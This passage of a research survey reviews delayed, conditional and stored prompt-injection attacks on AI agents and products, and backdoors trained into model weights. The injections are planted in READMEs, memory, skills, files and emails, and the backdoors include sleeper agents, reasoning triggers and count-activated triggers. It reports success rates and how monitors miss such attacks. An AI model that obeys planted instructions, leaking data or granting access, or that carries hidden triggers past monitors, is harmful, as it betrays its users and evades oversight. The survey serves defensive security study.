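Commercial products add their own safeguards to the model. In August 2026, Szczepaniak and colleagues tried 30 conditional attacks and 30 matching immediate ones on each of nine products. For the eight coding agents, they planted the attack text in the README file of a code repository they controlled. The user asked the agent to download and read the repository, and then sent a harmless message containing the trigger. An attack succeeded if made-up confidential data reached the researchers' server. With Google Assistant, the goals were to control home devices, find the user's location, delete calendar events or stream video.

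| Product | Model | Immediate | Conditional | 95% interval, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3% | 83% | 66–93% |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI Code-1-Flash, low | 0% | 70% | 52–83% |
| Devin CLI | SWE 1.6 Slow | 0% | 57% | 39–73% |
| Amazon Kiro CLI | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 57% | 39–73% |
| Cursor CLI | Composer 2.5 Fast | 0% | 53% | 36–70% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 53% | 36–70% |
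| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 50% | 33–67% |
| Google Assistant | (not stated) | 0% | 50% | 33–67% |
| OpenAI Codex | GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 0% | 43% | 27–61% |

With 30 trials each, the confidence intervals are too wide to rank most of the products. But 0 successes out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of at most 11%, so for every product the difference between the two versions is far too large to be chance. Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that a better-written immediate attack might have narrowed the difference.

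Several products ran on small or cheap models. Codex used a "mini" model with little reasoning, Gemini CLI used Flash-Lite, and Claude Code used Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude models. The results show that these products' own safeguards let conditional text through, but are a poor guide to how the same products would perform with their makers' best models. Kiro and Qwen Code used the same model and scored almost the same. This is consistent with the model mattering more than the product around it, but two products are too few to establish that.

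The Google Assistant result is the most informative because Google had already spent months addressing this kind of attack. Nine months after the company confirmed its second round of fixes, half of the conditional attacks still worked. Either the fixes missed these wordings or they did not fully cover this product. Szczepaniak and colleagues were still notifying the vendors when they published, so the vendors may have fixed some of these weaknesses since. The researchers also trained detectors on conditional text (see the section on screening).

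### A model trained to resist injection

SecAlign trains a model to treat instructions inside data as content rather than follow them. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B with this training, on the same 2,002 pairs as the original model. The training reduced the success of immediate instructions from 18.7% to zero. It also stopped conditional instructions from taking effect in the first turn, which had happened in 12.0% of tests, but their success in the second turn fell only from 17.1% to 11.8%.

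The researchers attribute this to where the planted text appears in each turn. In the first turn, it arrives in a tool result, which SecAlign has trained the model to treat as untrusted. By the trigger turn, it is part of the conversation history, which the model treats as trusted, and the only new text is a harmless message from the user.

The training method in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) fits this account. Each example has one instruction and one passage of data, with a second instruction inserted somewhere in the data. Training rewards the answer the model would have given without the insertion and penalises the answer to the inserted instruction. No example covers the case where the model reads the data in one turn and could follow the inserted instruction in the next.

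If that were the whole problem, training on two-turn examples should help considerably. Szczepaniak and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign further on 1,200 such examples, in which the better response was not to act on the injected instruction when the trigger came. The attack success rate fell from 11.8% to 9.6% at its lowest, then rose to 10.4% by the end of training. This is some evidence against the explanation, though 1,200 examples is a small amount of training, and the researchers deliberately excluded four common closing phrases from it.

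There is a more basic difficulty. The immediate instructions were in the conversation history during the second turn too, and Meta-SecAlign never acted on them. Being in the history is therefore not enough. The conditional attacks also had wording that the user's message then matched, and the experiment changed wording and timing together. Only two of the four possible combinations have results:

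| | Meant to take effect in the first turn | Meant to take effect in the second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 0.0% | Not measured |
| Conditional wording | Not measured | 11.8% |

Filling the two empty cells would test this explanation. The first needs a plain command to act in the next reply, whatever the user writes. The second needs a command with a condition that the user's request already meets when the agent opens the document. If trust in the history is the cause, Meta-SecAlign should often follow the first command and resist the second. If the model has instead never learned that conditional sentences can be hostile, it should resist the first and often follow the second.

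Another test would change only how the software presents the attack. At the trigger turn, the software could show the old tool result again, marked as untrusted data. A sharp fall in the success rate would support the explanation.

It would also help to rerun the trigger turn with the document deleted and the agent's first reply left in place. If the agent still acted, that reply must have preserved the instruction, as Gemini's summary did in Rehberger's demonstration. The planted text would then be in the history as the model's own words, to which training about untrusted data does not apply.

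## Instructions stored in memory, files and skills

Closing a chat with the purchasing assistant clears its conversation history, including any dormant instruction in it. To outlast the session, planted text has to get into something that later sessions use, such as a memory, a file or a skill. It then has to re-enter the model's context, perhaps during a request unrelated to the document it came from. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) defines a stored prompt injection as one that meets both conditions and also changes what the agent does. The original wording doesn't have to remain, as long as it still has an influence.

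### Getting stored and getting retrieved

How hard it is to get text stored and retrieved depends on the kind of storage.

| Storage | Getting written and kept | Getting retrieved for a later request |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Automatic, until the session ends or compaction drops the text | Automatic with every message in the session |
| Sliding-window memory | Automatic, but new text pushes out the oldest | Automatic while the text is in the window |
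| Searchable memory | The agent or a separate program has to save it, but it then stays | Only if a search matches it to the request |
| Workspace files | The agent has to write it into a file, or the file arrives with it | Automatic for start-up files, otherwise only if the agent opens the file |
| Skills | The agent has to revise a skill, or the user installs a bad one | Only when a task calls for that skill |

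A sliding-window memory keeps the most recent text up to a fixed length. If the purchasing assistant's window holds 20 notes and it writes five a week, a note about a brochure lasts four weeks. A searchable memory may keep the note for years but shows the model only a few notes at a time. The software converts each note m and each request q into an embedding, a list of numbers E that represents its meaning, and ranks the notes by cosine similarity:

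sim(q, m) = E(q) · E(m) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(m)‖)

The model receives the notes with the highest scores. A supplier's false certificate only has to match questions about pumps, but an attacker who wants a copy of every email the assistant sends needs text that is retrieved whatever the buyer asks.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that does not. A hostile email can sit in an inbox for months without the agent saving anything, but it takes effect only if a request leads the agent back to it. With ChatGPT's saved memories, the attacker has to get the text saved, but ChatGPT then includes it in every later conversation.

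The stored text can be a fact, a record of past experience or a procedure. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) rates procedures as a more serious target than facts or records because they directly control what the agent does. Its attacks on the memories of two agents succeeded about 50% of the time on average.

### Earlier attacks on memory

The early studies gave the attacker more access than a supplier has. AgentPoison (2024) showed that an attacker could take control of an agent when it retrieved a few malicious entries from its memory or knowledge base, but it assumed the attacker could put them there. MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary queries. According to *The Envelope Layer* (2026), these queries led the agent to save records that looked like normal reasoning but contained malicious steps. This attack is a threat mainly where several people share one memory.

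MemoryGraft, also from 2025, planted false records of success. Agents that learn from experience tend to repeat whatever seems to have worked before, so such a record can steer them without containing an instruction.

### Saving, retrieval and use measured separately

A supplier can provide a document but has no direct access to the memory and no account on the system. The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) is in the same position, and hides text in a document to try to get an assistant to save a false memory about its user, such as a preferred brand or a rule about where to send files.

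The researchers then mixed false memories with harmless ones and started new sessions without the document. Half of the requests in these sessions were related to the false memory. A separate model chose which memories the assistant would see. The table covers false memories meant to change the assistant's actions. The "acted on" columns count only sessions in which the assistant saw the false memory.

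| Model | Saved | Retrieved, related request | Acted on, related request | Retrieved, unrelated request | Acted on, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% | 6% |

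Models varied greatly in the share of false memories they saved, while retrieval depended almost entirely on the topic. For GPT-5.4, a stored memory had roughly an 81% chance of changing the agent's actions after a related request (0.98 × 0.83) and a 2% chance after an unrelated one (0.13 × 0.14). Showing the model every memory removes the retrieval factor, but the models also tended to ignore memories unrelated to the task.

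Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved few of these memories but acted on 60% of them when they were relevant and already in its context. Like the Claude models in the canary study, it was protected mostly at the write step. This protection was weaker for false memories about preferences and beliefs, 64.2% of which it saved.

### The Sleeper Attack benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Sleeper Attack benchmark to compare different kinds of storage. It has 474 basic cases, each in four versions, for a total of 1,896. One version is an immediate injection, and the other three pass the hostile text through the conversation history, a memory or a skill. The hostile text arrives in a tool's output, and in the three stored versions a harmless later request triggers it. A language model simulates the tools' outputs, and a program checks whether the agent made the harmful calls with the attacker's values.

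The benchmark uses three attack strategies. A hidden command tells the agent to do something harmful later. An information-seeking command has the agent first ask the user for details the attack needs, then carry out the attack. A false fact replaces information the agent will use, without giving a command. The table shows average success rates for seven models. The last column is calculated from the three before it.

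| Planted text | Immediate | Conversation history | Memory | Skills | Average of the three stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% | 32.9% |
| Information-seeking command | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% | 32.1% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% | 56.1% |

All three strategies worked much better from storage than in the immediate version. Li and colleagues' overall averages (26.8%, 24.2% and 45.6%) are lower than those in the last column because they include the immediate version.

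The most dangerous place to store a hidden command depended on the model:

| Model | Immediate | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 34.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 6.2% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9% | 74.1% | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4 followed none of the commands that stayed in its history but over a third of those stored in memory or skills. In the history, a command appears inside a tool's output, where the model has learned not to follow commands. Once the agent saves the command, it reappears as one of the agent's own notes. This would explain GPT-5.4's results but not those of DeepSeek-R1, which followed far more commands from its history than from its memory.

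Skills may be dangerous for Gemini-3.1-Pro because an agent opens a skill to learn how to do a task, so a planted command can look like one of the steps. However, Li and colleagues wrote a separate attack template for each combination of strategy and storage, so some of the differences between columns may come from how well each template worked.

The rates for information-seeking commands are probably higher than they would be in real conversations, because the user in these tests was another language model whose job was to supply the information. In one run, the user asked Qwen3.5-Plus about coffee shops. The agent asked for the identifier of a private code repository and a collaborator's name, gave the collaborator access, and then listed the coffee shops. A real user might well have wondered why the agent needed those details.

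Attacks also succeeded in OpenCode, a coding agent with real file, database and web functions. Li and colleagues ran 150 tasks on each of two models, and the attack success rate was 40.0% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Why false facts did more damage

The agents saved false facts less often than hidden commands, yet the false facts succeeded more often. Li and colleagues counted the runs in which the agent updated its memory or skills. Dividing the successes by those runs gives the last column here:

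| Planted text | Storage | Agent made an update | Attack succeeded | Success after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | Memory | 84.1% | 32.4% | 39% |
| Hidden command | Skills | 81.3% | 39.2% | 48% |
| False fact | Memory | 70.3% | 40.7% | 58% |
| False fact | Skills | 65.6% | 58.8% | 90% |

A hidden command tells the agent to do something the user never requested, which gives a model trained to resist prompt injection a reason to refuse, whereas a false fact changes a detail of something the user does want. In a simulated shop, Qwen3.5-Flash asked for confirmation before deleting a product in the immediate version of the attack. In the stored version, the history already contained a product number supplied by the attacker. When the user asked the agent to remove the discontinued product it had saved, the agent deleted the product the attacker had chosen. The user had asked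 for a deletion, so a check on the type of action would have found nothing wrong.

In that example, the agent needed the saved product number to do the job, so the user's request also retrieved the false fact. A hidden command, however, works only if the agent notices that it applies and then does extra work that the user's task doesn't need.

The comparison is not perfectly matched, however, because attacks on accounts and computer systems make up 80 of the 150 basic cases with false facts but only 34 of the 162 with hidden commands. Some models were also more susceptible to hidden commands than to false facts. DeepSeek-R1 followed 51.0% of stored hidden commands on average and acted on 44.7% of stored false facts. GPT-5.4 followed 35.2% of stored hidden commands and acted on 14.0% of stored false facts.

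### Longer gaps and new sessions

In the main tests, the trigger came in the next request. Li and colleagues also delayed the trigger for false facts until as late as the twentieth request. The attack's success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the false fact was in the conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill. The rate also fell less for memory than for history. An agent reloads a skill when it needs it, whereas a line in the history gets further from the newest message with every request.

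In another test, agents running on two Qwen models received a second trigger in a new session if they had updated their memory or skills but the attack had failed. For Qwen3.5-Plus with hidden commands in memory, this raised the success rate among all runs with an update from 41.0% to 85.6%. About 76% of the failed attacks therefore worked on the second attempt, compared with 41.0% on the first, so the rise came from more than just trying twice. Perhaps the agent relied more on its memory when it had no conversation to consult.

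For the same model, the share with hidden commands in skills rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. Still, the memory result is worrying for a user who starts a new session because something looked wrong.

### Memory that rewrites what it stores

Many agents save a reflection on a session, or lessons for next time, rather than a word-for-word record. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects planted text. Web agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash first did tasks that led them to the attacker's pages, then did 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. The attack success rate was the share of those 20 rounds in which the agent carried out the planted command.

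The attack succeeded in about 77% of rounds when the agent stored raw history in memory. The rate fell to about 12% when the agent stored reflections and to 3–15% when it stored refined lessons, because rewriting often removed the long planted text as noise.

Yang and colleagues reject rewriting as a defence because even at a 15% rate, a command can become a permanent rule. They designed the attack to survive deletion and search, not rewriting, so an attacker who planned for rewriting might do better.

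The planted text stayed in a sliding-window memory by causing the agent to renew it before it dropped out. It was still there at the end of every test, while ordinary injections disappeared once the window had filled. For searchable memory, the researchers worded the text to match many kinds of request. The agents stored about 240 copies in a memory of some 3,000 entries, or roughly 8%, and these copies took about 23 of the top 50 search results.

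The searchable-memory test used 300 rounds of tasks designed to send the agent to hostile pages, which is far more exposure than a supplier with one brochure would get.

### Attacks spread over several files

An attacker can also split an instruction so that no single file contains all of it. For example, the attacker might write in one note that release reports need a diagnostic section, then use a separate settings file to fill that section with private text. Tan and colleagues included such attacks in ClawTrojan, which they built alongside a defence called DASGuard (see the section on tracking where text came from).

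ClawTrojan has 339 attack chains with 919 attacked steps, an average of 2.7 per chain. They take place in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its rules, memory and projects in local files. The chains end with the agent leaking information, falsifying a document, changing the user's task or taking an outside action such as sending a message. Without a defence, GPT-5.4 failed at 95.5% of the attacked steps, and the attack succeeded at every attacked step in 89.1% of the chains.

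These rates largely reflect how Tan and colleagues made the cases. They ran each chain on GPT-5.4, repaired it if it didn't produce the expected result, and then checked it on GLM-5.1. The 95.5% is therefore a rate for attacks fitted to GPT-5.4, and doesn't measure how often multi-step attacks in general would succeed against it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no stated role in the repairs and still failed at 88.0% of steps, so the attacks do transfer to other models. But even that rate excludes attacks that could not be made to work. GPT-5.4 also judged whether each attack had succeeded.

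### Text already in an agent's files

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about planting instructions in memory. They studied Claude Code and Codex in the workspace of a fictional software engineer, which included instructions to record anything useful for later. Even so, in early attempts, outside content did not easily get the agents to change their own memory files. The paper gives no success rates or number of attempts, so this finding is only an impression.

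For their main tests, the researchers wrote a harmful rule directly into the files and then gave the agent routine work. One rule had the agent add code that displays the user's private login key, another had it install a software package with known security holes, and the third had it recommend a particular credit card. Each cell shows how often the agent followed the rule in a single session and, from separate runs, how often the rule was still in the files after three sessions.

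| Model | Login key | Unsafe package | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80%, kept 100% | 100%, kept 100% | 10%, kept 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, kept 100% | 90%, kept 100% | 0%, kept 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, kept 0% | 0%, kept 100% | 40%, kept 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, kept 20% | 80%, kept 100% | 100%, kept 100% |

Each figure comes from ten runs, so a 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. The three rules were also in different files. The file with the login-key rule loads automatically, while the agent had to open the other two, so differences between the columns may not be due to the goals alone.

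The two stronger models never exposed the login key, but both usually installed the unsafe package, a step that looked like ordinary project setup. The credit-card rule could easily pass for a user's preference. GPT-5.5 followed it every time, but Opus 4.7 never did.

Refusing to follow a rule did not remove it. Opus 4.7 recognised the credit-card rule as a likely injection and asked the user whether to delete it. This respects the user's control over the files, but the rule stays if the user doesn't answer, and a weaker model may read it next. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 often replaced the login-key rule with one against exposing secrets.

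GPT-5.2's 0% score for the unsafe package is misleading. The model never installed the package itself, but in one case it copied the instruction into the start-up file, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to install the package.

An agent's own work can also make a planted rule look normal. In the three-session runs, Haiku 4.5 added the login-key code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of third sessions, by which time a program it had written earlier already contained the code. Other agents became more cautious after seeing the login-key rule. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 installed the unsafe package in 70% and 50% of runs, respectively, when the package rule came first, but never installed it when the login-key rule came first and they had refused it.

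### Planting and activation

Much of ClawTrojan starts with poisoned files, so it mainly measures activation, which is what happens when an agent reads text already in storage. ClawTrojan's high rates are therefore consistent with the difficulty that Gadgil and colleagues had with planting. Activation was also common in *Bad Memory*, at least for some rules and models.

The remaining disagreement is about how often attackers can plant false memories, and differences in attack quality explain much of it. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent personal agents one hostile email among ordinary ones. Hand-written emails never caused GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save a false memory. When the agents checked the inbox in the background, emails written by a model trained for the purpose succeeded in 96.4% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 73.2% with Claude Sonnet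 4.6.

Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar gap on GPT-5.5. An earlier attack got 4.2% of false preferences and beliefs saved, while text refined by automated search got 99.8% saved. A few failed attempts by hand are therefore poor evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

The software around the model also affects how many false memories it saves. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it the memory set-up of Claude or Gemini. The files in *Bad Memory* hold rules for the agent, and agents may resist changes to them more than changes to a memory designed to collect facts about the user.

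The next table separates the two stages. The activation rates for Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues are calculated from their published results.

| Study | How the text got into storage | Planting | Activation once stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgil and colleagues | The researchers put it there | Early attempts failed, no rates given | 0–100%, depending on model and rule |
| Tan and colleagues | The benchmark put much of it there | Not measured separately | 88.0–95.5% of attacked steps |
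| Li and colleagues | The agent saved it from a tool's output | 66–84% | 39–90% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | The assistant saved it from a document | 6.5–97.0% | 60–89% for related requests |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent saved it from an email | 0% by hand, 73.2–96.4% with trained emails | 91–98% |

The rows use different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The planting rates for Li and colleagues count any update to memory or skills, while those for Pulipaka and colleagues cover only memories meant to change actions. But in every study that measured both stages, at least some models often acted on planted text once it was in storage and relevant to the request. A model that rarely saves such text can still follow it if it reaches storage through another model, a user or an installed file.

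*AgentCanary* (2026) also found that poisoned memory worked on most of the models it tested, but Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception. In its tests of poisoned skills, safety scores fell sharply for all twelve models when the harmful part was in a skill's program files instead of its description. An agent that reads only the description before using a skill would miss the harmful part.

### Demonstrations on deployed products

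Researchers have shown that stored injections work in commercial products. Brodt and colleagues list 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Persistence was involved in none of the three from 2023, five of the 12 from 2024, and 12 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The list mixes demonstrations with real attacks and includes hostile emails and documents that stay where an assistant will find them, so it does not show how common such attacks are in practice.

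Several of the demonstrations targeted ChatGPT's memory. In SpAIware, from September 2024, a web page planted an instruction that made ChatGPT keep sending the user's data to the attacker in later conversations. A month later, ZombAI stored an instruction to fetch new commands from a GitHub page, so the attacker could change what the assistant did without planting anything again. ZombieAgent, from January 2026 and separate from the study by Yang and colleagues, started with an email or file and could also spread copies of itself. Rehberger demonstrated a similar attack on Gemini's memory.

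Coding agents have had similar problems. An August 2025 demonstration used source code to plant a lasting instruction in the memory of the coding assistant Windsurf. In 2026, Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco used a malicious software package to alter Claude Code's memory. The change affected every project and survived restarts, and the agent then gave the user insecure advice. In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed the capability they had exploited. The attacker's code was already running on the user's computer, so this demonstration provides little evidence about whether a document alone could have done the same.

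Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attacks by hand on live websites. The false memory got into ChatGPT and Claude in 24 of 25 cases each, and into Kimi in 22 of 25. They chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments, so these are not general success rates. The live trials do show that the earlier results were not just an effect of the test software.

### Attacks found in use

There is less evidence of attacks outside research. According to Automation Switch's *how ai agent memory gets poisoned*, Microsoft observed 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries that were intended to poison assistants' memories, over 60 days in early 2026. The figure counts attempts and does not show how many assistants saved the text or later acted on it.

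Pulipaka and colleagues cite Microsoft's report when discussing planted recommendations. A company would have an obvious reason to plant them. A stored recommendation can be hard to recognise as an attack, as the credit-card rule showed with GPT-5.5.

In the other case, attackers spread malicious skills through ClawHub, a site where people share skills for agents, according to a report by the security company Snyk that Gadgil and colleagues cite. The skills poisoned the files that store an agent's memory and personality, so that the attack would persist. The attackers offered the skills for people to install, so they did not have to persuade an agent to save text from a stranger's document.

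## Triggers trained into the model itself

In the attacks described so far, the attacker plants text without changing the model. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it appears only when a trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from a contextual backdoor, in which memory or retrieved documents supply the hidden rule, as in AgentPoison. The two can produce similar behaviour, but attackers need different access to plant them and defenders need different remedies.

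| | Trigger planted in text | Trigger trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can plant it | Anybody whose document the system reads | Somebody who supplies the model, an add-on to it or its training data |
| How long it lasts | Until the text leaves the session or the storage | Until the operator replaces the model or retrains it successfully |
| What a defender can inspect | The text itself | The model's behaviour and internal activity, since the weights are unreadable |
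| Effect of clearing memory | Removes the instruction if it was stored there | Leaves the backdoor in place |
| Effect of changing the model | Leaves the instruction for the next model to read | Removes the backdoor |

To plant a trigger in a model, an attacker needs some influence over its training, which a supplier who only sends the purchasing assistant a brochure doesn't have. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) tests three ways to get that influence: poisoning the fine-tuning data, supplying a base model that already has a backdoor, and tampering with the environments in which developers train agents. A small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. Four guardrail models and one defence that examines the model's weights all failed to detect or prevent the leak.

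Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider a fourth route in *Unreal Thinking*. Their attacker publishes an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users attach to a model they have downloaded. The adapter leaves the original model unchanged, so checking that model would not reveal the attack.

### BadChain and Sleeper Agents

BadChain, by Zhen Xiang and colleagues, is one of two attacks from 2024 that are the usual starting points. The attacker adds a trigger and a false reasoning step to the worked examples in a prompt, and the model repeats that step when the trigger appears in a question. The attack involves no training, but Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* that the attacker must be able to edit the user's prompt.

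Two later studies that used BadChain for comparison report very different success rates. *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for fine-tuning with 5% poisoned data, and BadChain's average success rate on five models never exceeded 0.15%. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes BadChain as an attack on prompts and reports success rates of 59–89% on other reasoning tasks. BadChain may work much better in a prompt than in training data, but the difference in tasks could also explain part of the gap.

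In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared, such as a statement that the year was 2024. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), this backdoor persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and those trained with chain-of-thought reasoning. Foerster and colleagues add that safety training could strengthen the backdoor.

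*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) confirms that backdoors can persist through further training, but finds that their persistence depends heavily on the trigger. The experimenters poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then trained the model on clean data in three further stages. The table shows the share of cases in which a 4-billion-parameter model carried out the attack at least once in 32 attempts.

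| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The last two stages moved these rates by less than four percentage points, in no consistent direction, so they neither removed the backdoors nor clearly strengthened them. Measuring success over 32 attempts makes the rates look higher than they would for single attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7% over 32 attempts. With the ordinary string, the final rate was 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. This increase with size agrees with Sleeper Agents, although all of these models are tiny by current standards.

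### A trigger inside the reasoning

The trigger can appear in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything the user writes, as in *DarkMind* (2025). One version of the attack activates when the model adds numbers. It changes one of them by a fixed amount, and the error carries through the later steps. If the purchasing assistant had this backdoor, a buyer could set it off with any question that required adding up prices, and a filter on the buyer's messages would not find the trigger.

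In DarkMind, the attacker is a developer who writes the hidden rule into a customised assistant's standing instructions, so anyone who can read those instructions can find it. Foerster and colleagues tried to train a similar attack into a model's weights. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus the poisoned ones. In each poisoned example, the question and the final answer were correct, but the reasoning switched partway through to a different problem.

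Decomposed reasoning poison splits an attack across training examples so that no single example contains all of it. One set of examples leads from problem A to problem B, another from B to C, and a third from C to D. A model that learned all three links might start on A and end up solving D. Reaching B in its reasoning would trigger the switch to C.

The main test used four similar maths problems, with 100 new questions on each. The table shows how often the reasoning ended on a wrong problem and how often the final answer was also about a wrong problem.

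| Poisoned examples per problem | Reasoning diverted | Answer diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 30.8% | 4.5% |
| 70 | 63.8% | 14.0% |

With 70 examples per problem, the model made each of the three trained switches 70–80% of the time. The new part of the attack was chaining these switches, but the model rarely did so. It went from A through to C in only 3% of cases, and never from B to D or from A to D.

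Foerster and colleagues offer two reasons why the answers mostly stayed on the right problem. One is self-correction. The model sometimes identified the mismatch between the problems and reasoned its way back, which fits the high recovery rates that other researchers found after inserting errors into reasoning. However, Foerster and colleagues counted explicit corrections of this kind in only 17 of 680 samples (2.5%), so they can't account for most of the gap.

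The other reason is that the model often returned to the original problem as soon as it reached the special marker that separates its reasoning from its answer. Every poisoned training example paired diverted reasoning with a correct answer, which in effect taught the model to ignore the diversion when answering.

A further test supports the second explanation. When Foerster and colleagues also poisoned the answers for the last link, answers to that problem went wrong 84% of the time, while the rate for the first two links stayed at about 14%. The difficulty therefore comes largely from keeping the answers clean, which the attacker does to make the poison harder to spot in the training data. The result is good news about that particular attack, but it doesn't show that reasoning models resist backdoors in general.

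Keeping the answers clean hid the poison quite well. Foerster and colleagues asked another model, DeepSeek-R1, to flag training examples with inconsistent reasoning. It caught 63.8% of the poisoned examples in one problem set but also flagged 43.9% of the harmless ones, because even unpoisoned reasoning often contains detours and mistakes.

### Sound reasoning with a wrong answer

MirageBackdoor does the opposite, leaving the reasoning correct and changing only the answer. With this backdoor, the purchasing assistant could correctly calculate that Supplier A costs €52,200 and Supplier B €53,040, then recommend B.

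Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets of maths and common-sense questions. The trigger was an ordinary phrase, and rewordings of it also worked. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack's average success rate on each model was between 83.7% and 95.8%. Accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed close to that of a clean model. Training one model further on 1,000 clean examples per dataset lowered the attack's success rate only from 95.8% to 92.1%, although this was a modest attempt to remove the trigger.

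GPT-5 judged the reasoning on school maths problems to be sound in 93–98% of cases when the trigger was present, about the same as without it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would therefore have little evidence of the attack. Comparing the reasoning with the answer is more promising, because the attack creates a mismatch between them. GPT-5 caught 49% of the attacks on average this way.

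That average combines surprisingly different detection rates. The check caught 80.3% of attacks on common-sense questions but only 5.7% on school maths, where a wrong final number should be easy to notice. Zeng and colleagues write that the check works well on structured maths, but their figures show the opposite. The detection rates therefore need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

Some experimental models reason by passing vectors (lists of numbers) from one step to the next instead of writing in words. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes a backdoor in such models. On one logic dataset, each vector, decoded separately, pointed to the correct answer, yet the model's output was wrong every time. A simple classifier could still separate triggered runs from clean ones perfectly using the first vector. But a defender normally needs examples of triggered runs to train such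 a classifier, and these are hard to get without knowing the trigger.

### Activation after a count

A backdoor can also stay inactive until its trigger has appeared many times. In an example from *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a common question about a stock. A financial chatbot answers it honestly thousands of times, then starts recommending a fraudulent investment once the count passes a threshold. A tester who knows the trigger and tries it only a few times sees nothing wrong.

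Their prototype counts the inputs that contain the trigger, O, and calculates

T(O) = a / (O + 1)ᵇ

The attack becomes fully active when T(O) falls below a cutoff c, which happens at a count of

O* = ⌈(a/c)^(1/b) − 1⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Ding and colleagues aimed for a threshold of 500, but the settings in their tables (a = 250,000, b = 2, c = 500) give a threshold of 22. Setting c to 1 gives 499, which matches their measured curves. On four text classification datasets, the attack almost never succeeded before the 500th trigger, apart from a few cases after the 400th. Once activated, it succeeded 98.7–100% of the time.

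The experiment is further from a chatbot than the example suggests. Ding and colleagues used BERT, an older model that sorted texts into categories, and their triggers were rare nonsense strings instead of common questions. The counter was a separate piece of logic attached to the model, because ordinary weights don't change during use and so can't keep a count by themselves. It reset whenever the model was reloaded. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that careful manual inspection could find the added logic.

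The Cancerous Backdoor makes a model worse in stages as the user writes more different trigger words. Imu and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason differently depending on a hidden stage marker. A separate controller counts the trigger words and adds the matching marker to the input. The last three columns show the average rate at which the three models behaved as intended at each stage.

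| Triggers seen | Intended behaviour | Text inference | Formal logic | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Sound reasoning, right answer | 91.1% | 99.5% | 85.6% |
| 3–4 | Gaps in the reasoning, right answer | 75.6% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| 5–6 | False reasoning, right answer | 77.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 7–8 | False reasoning, wrong answer | 96.7% | 99.1% | 92.2% |

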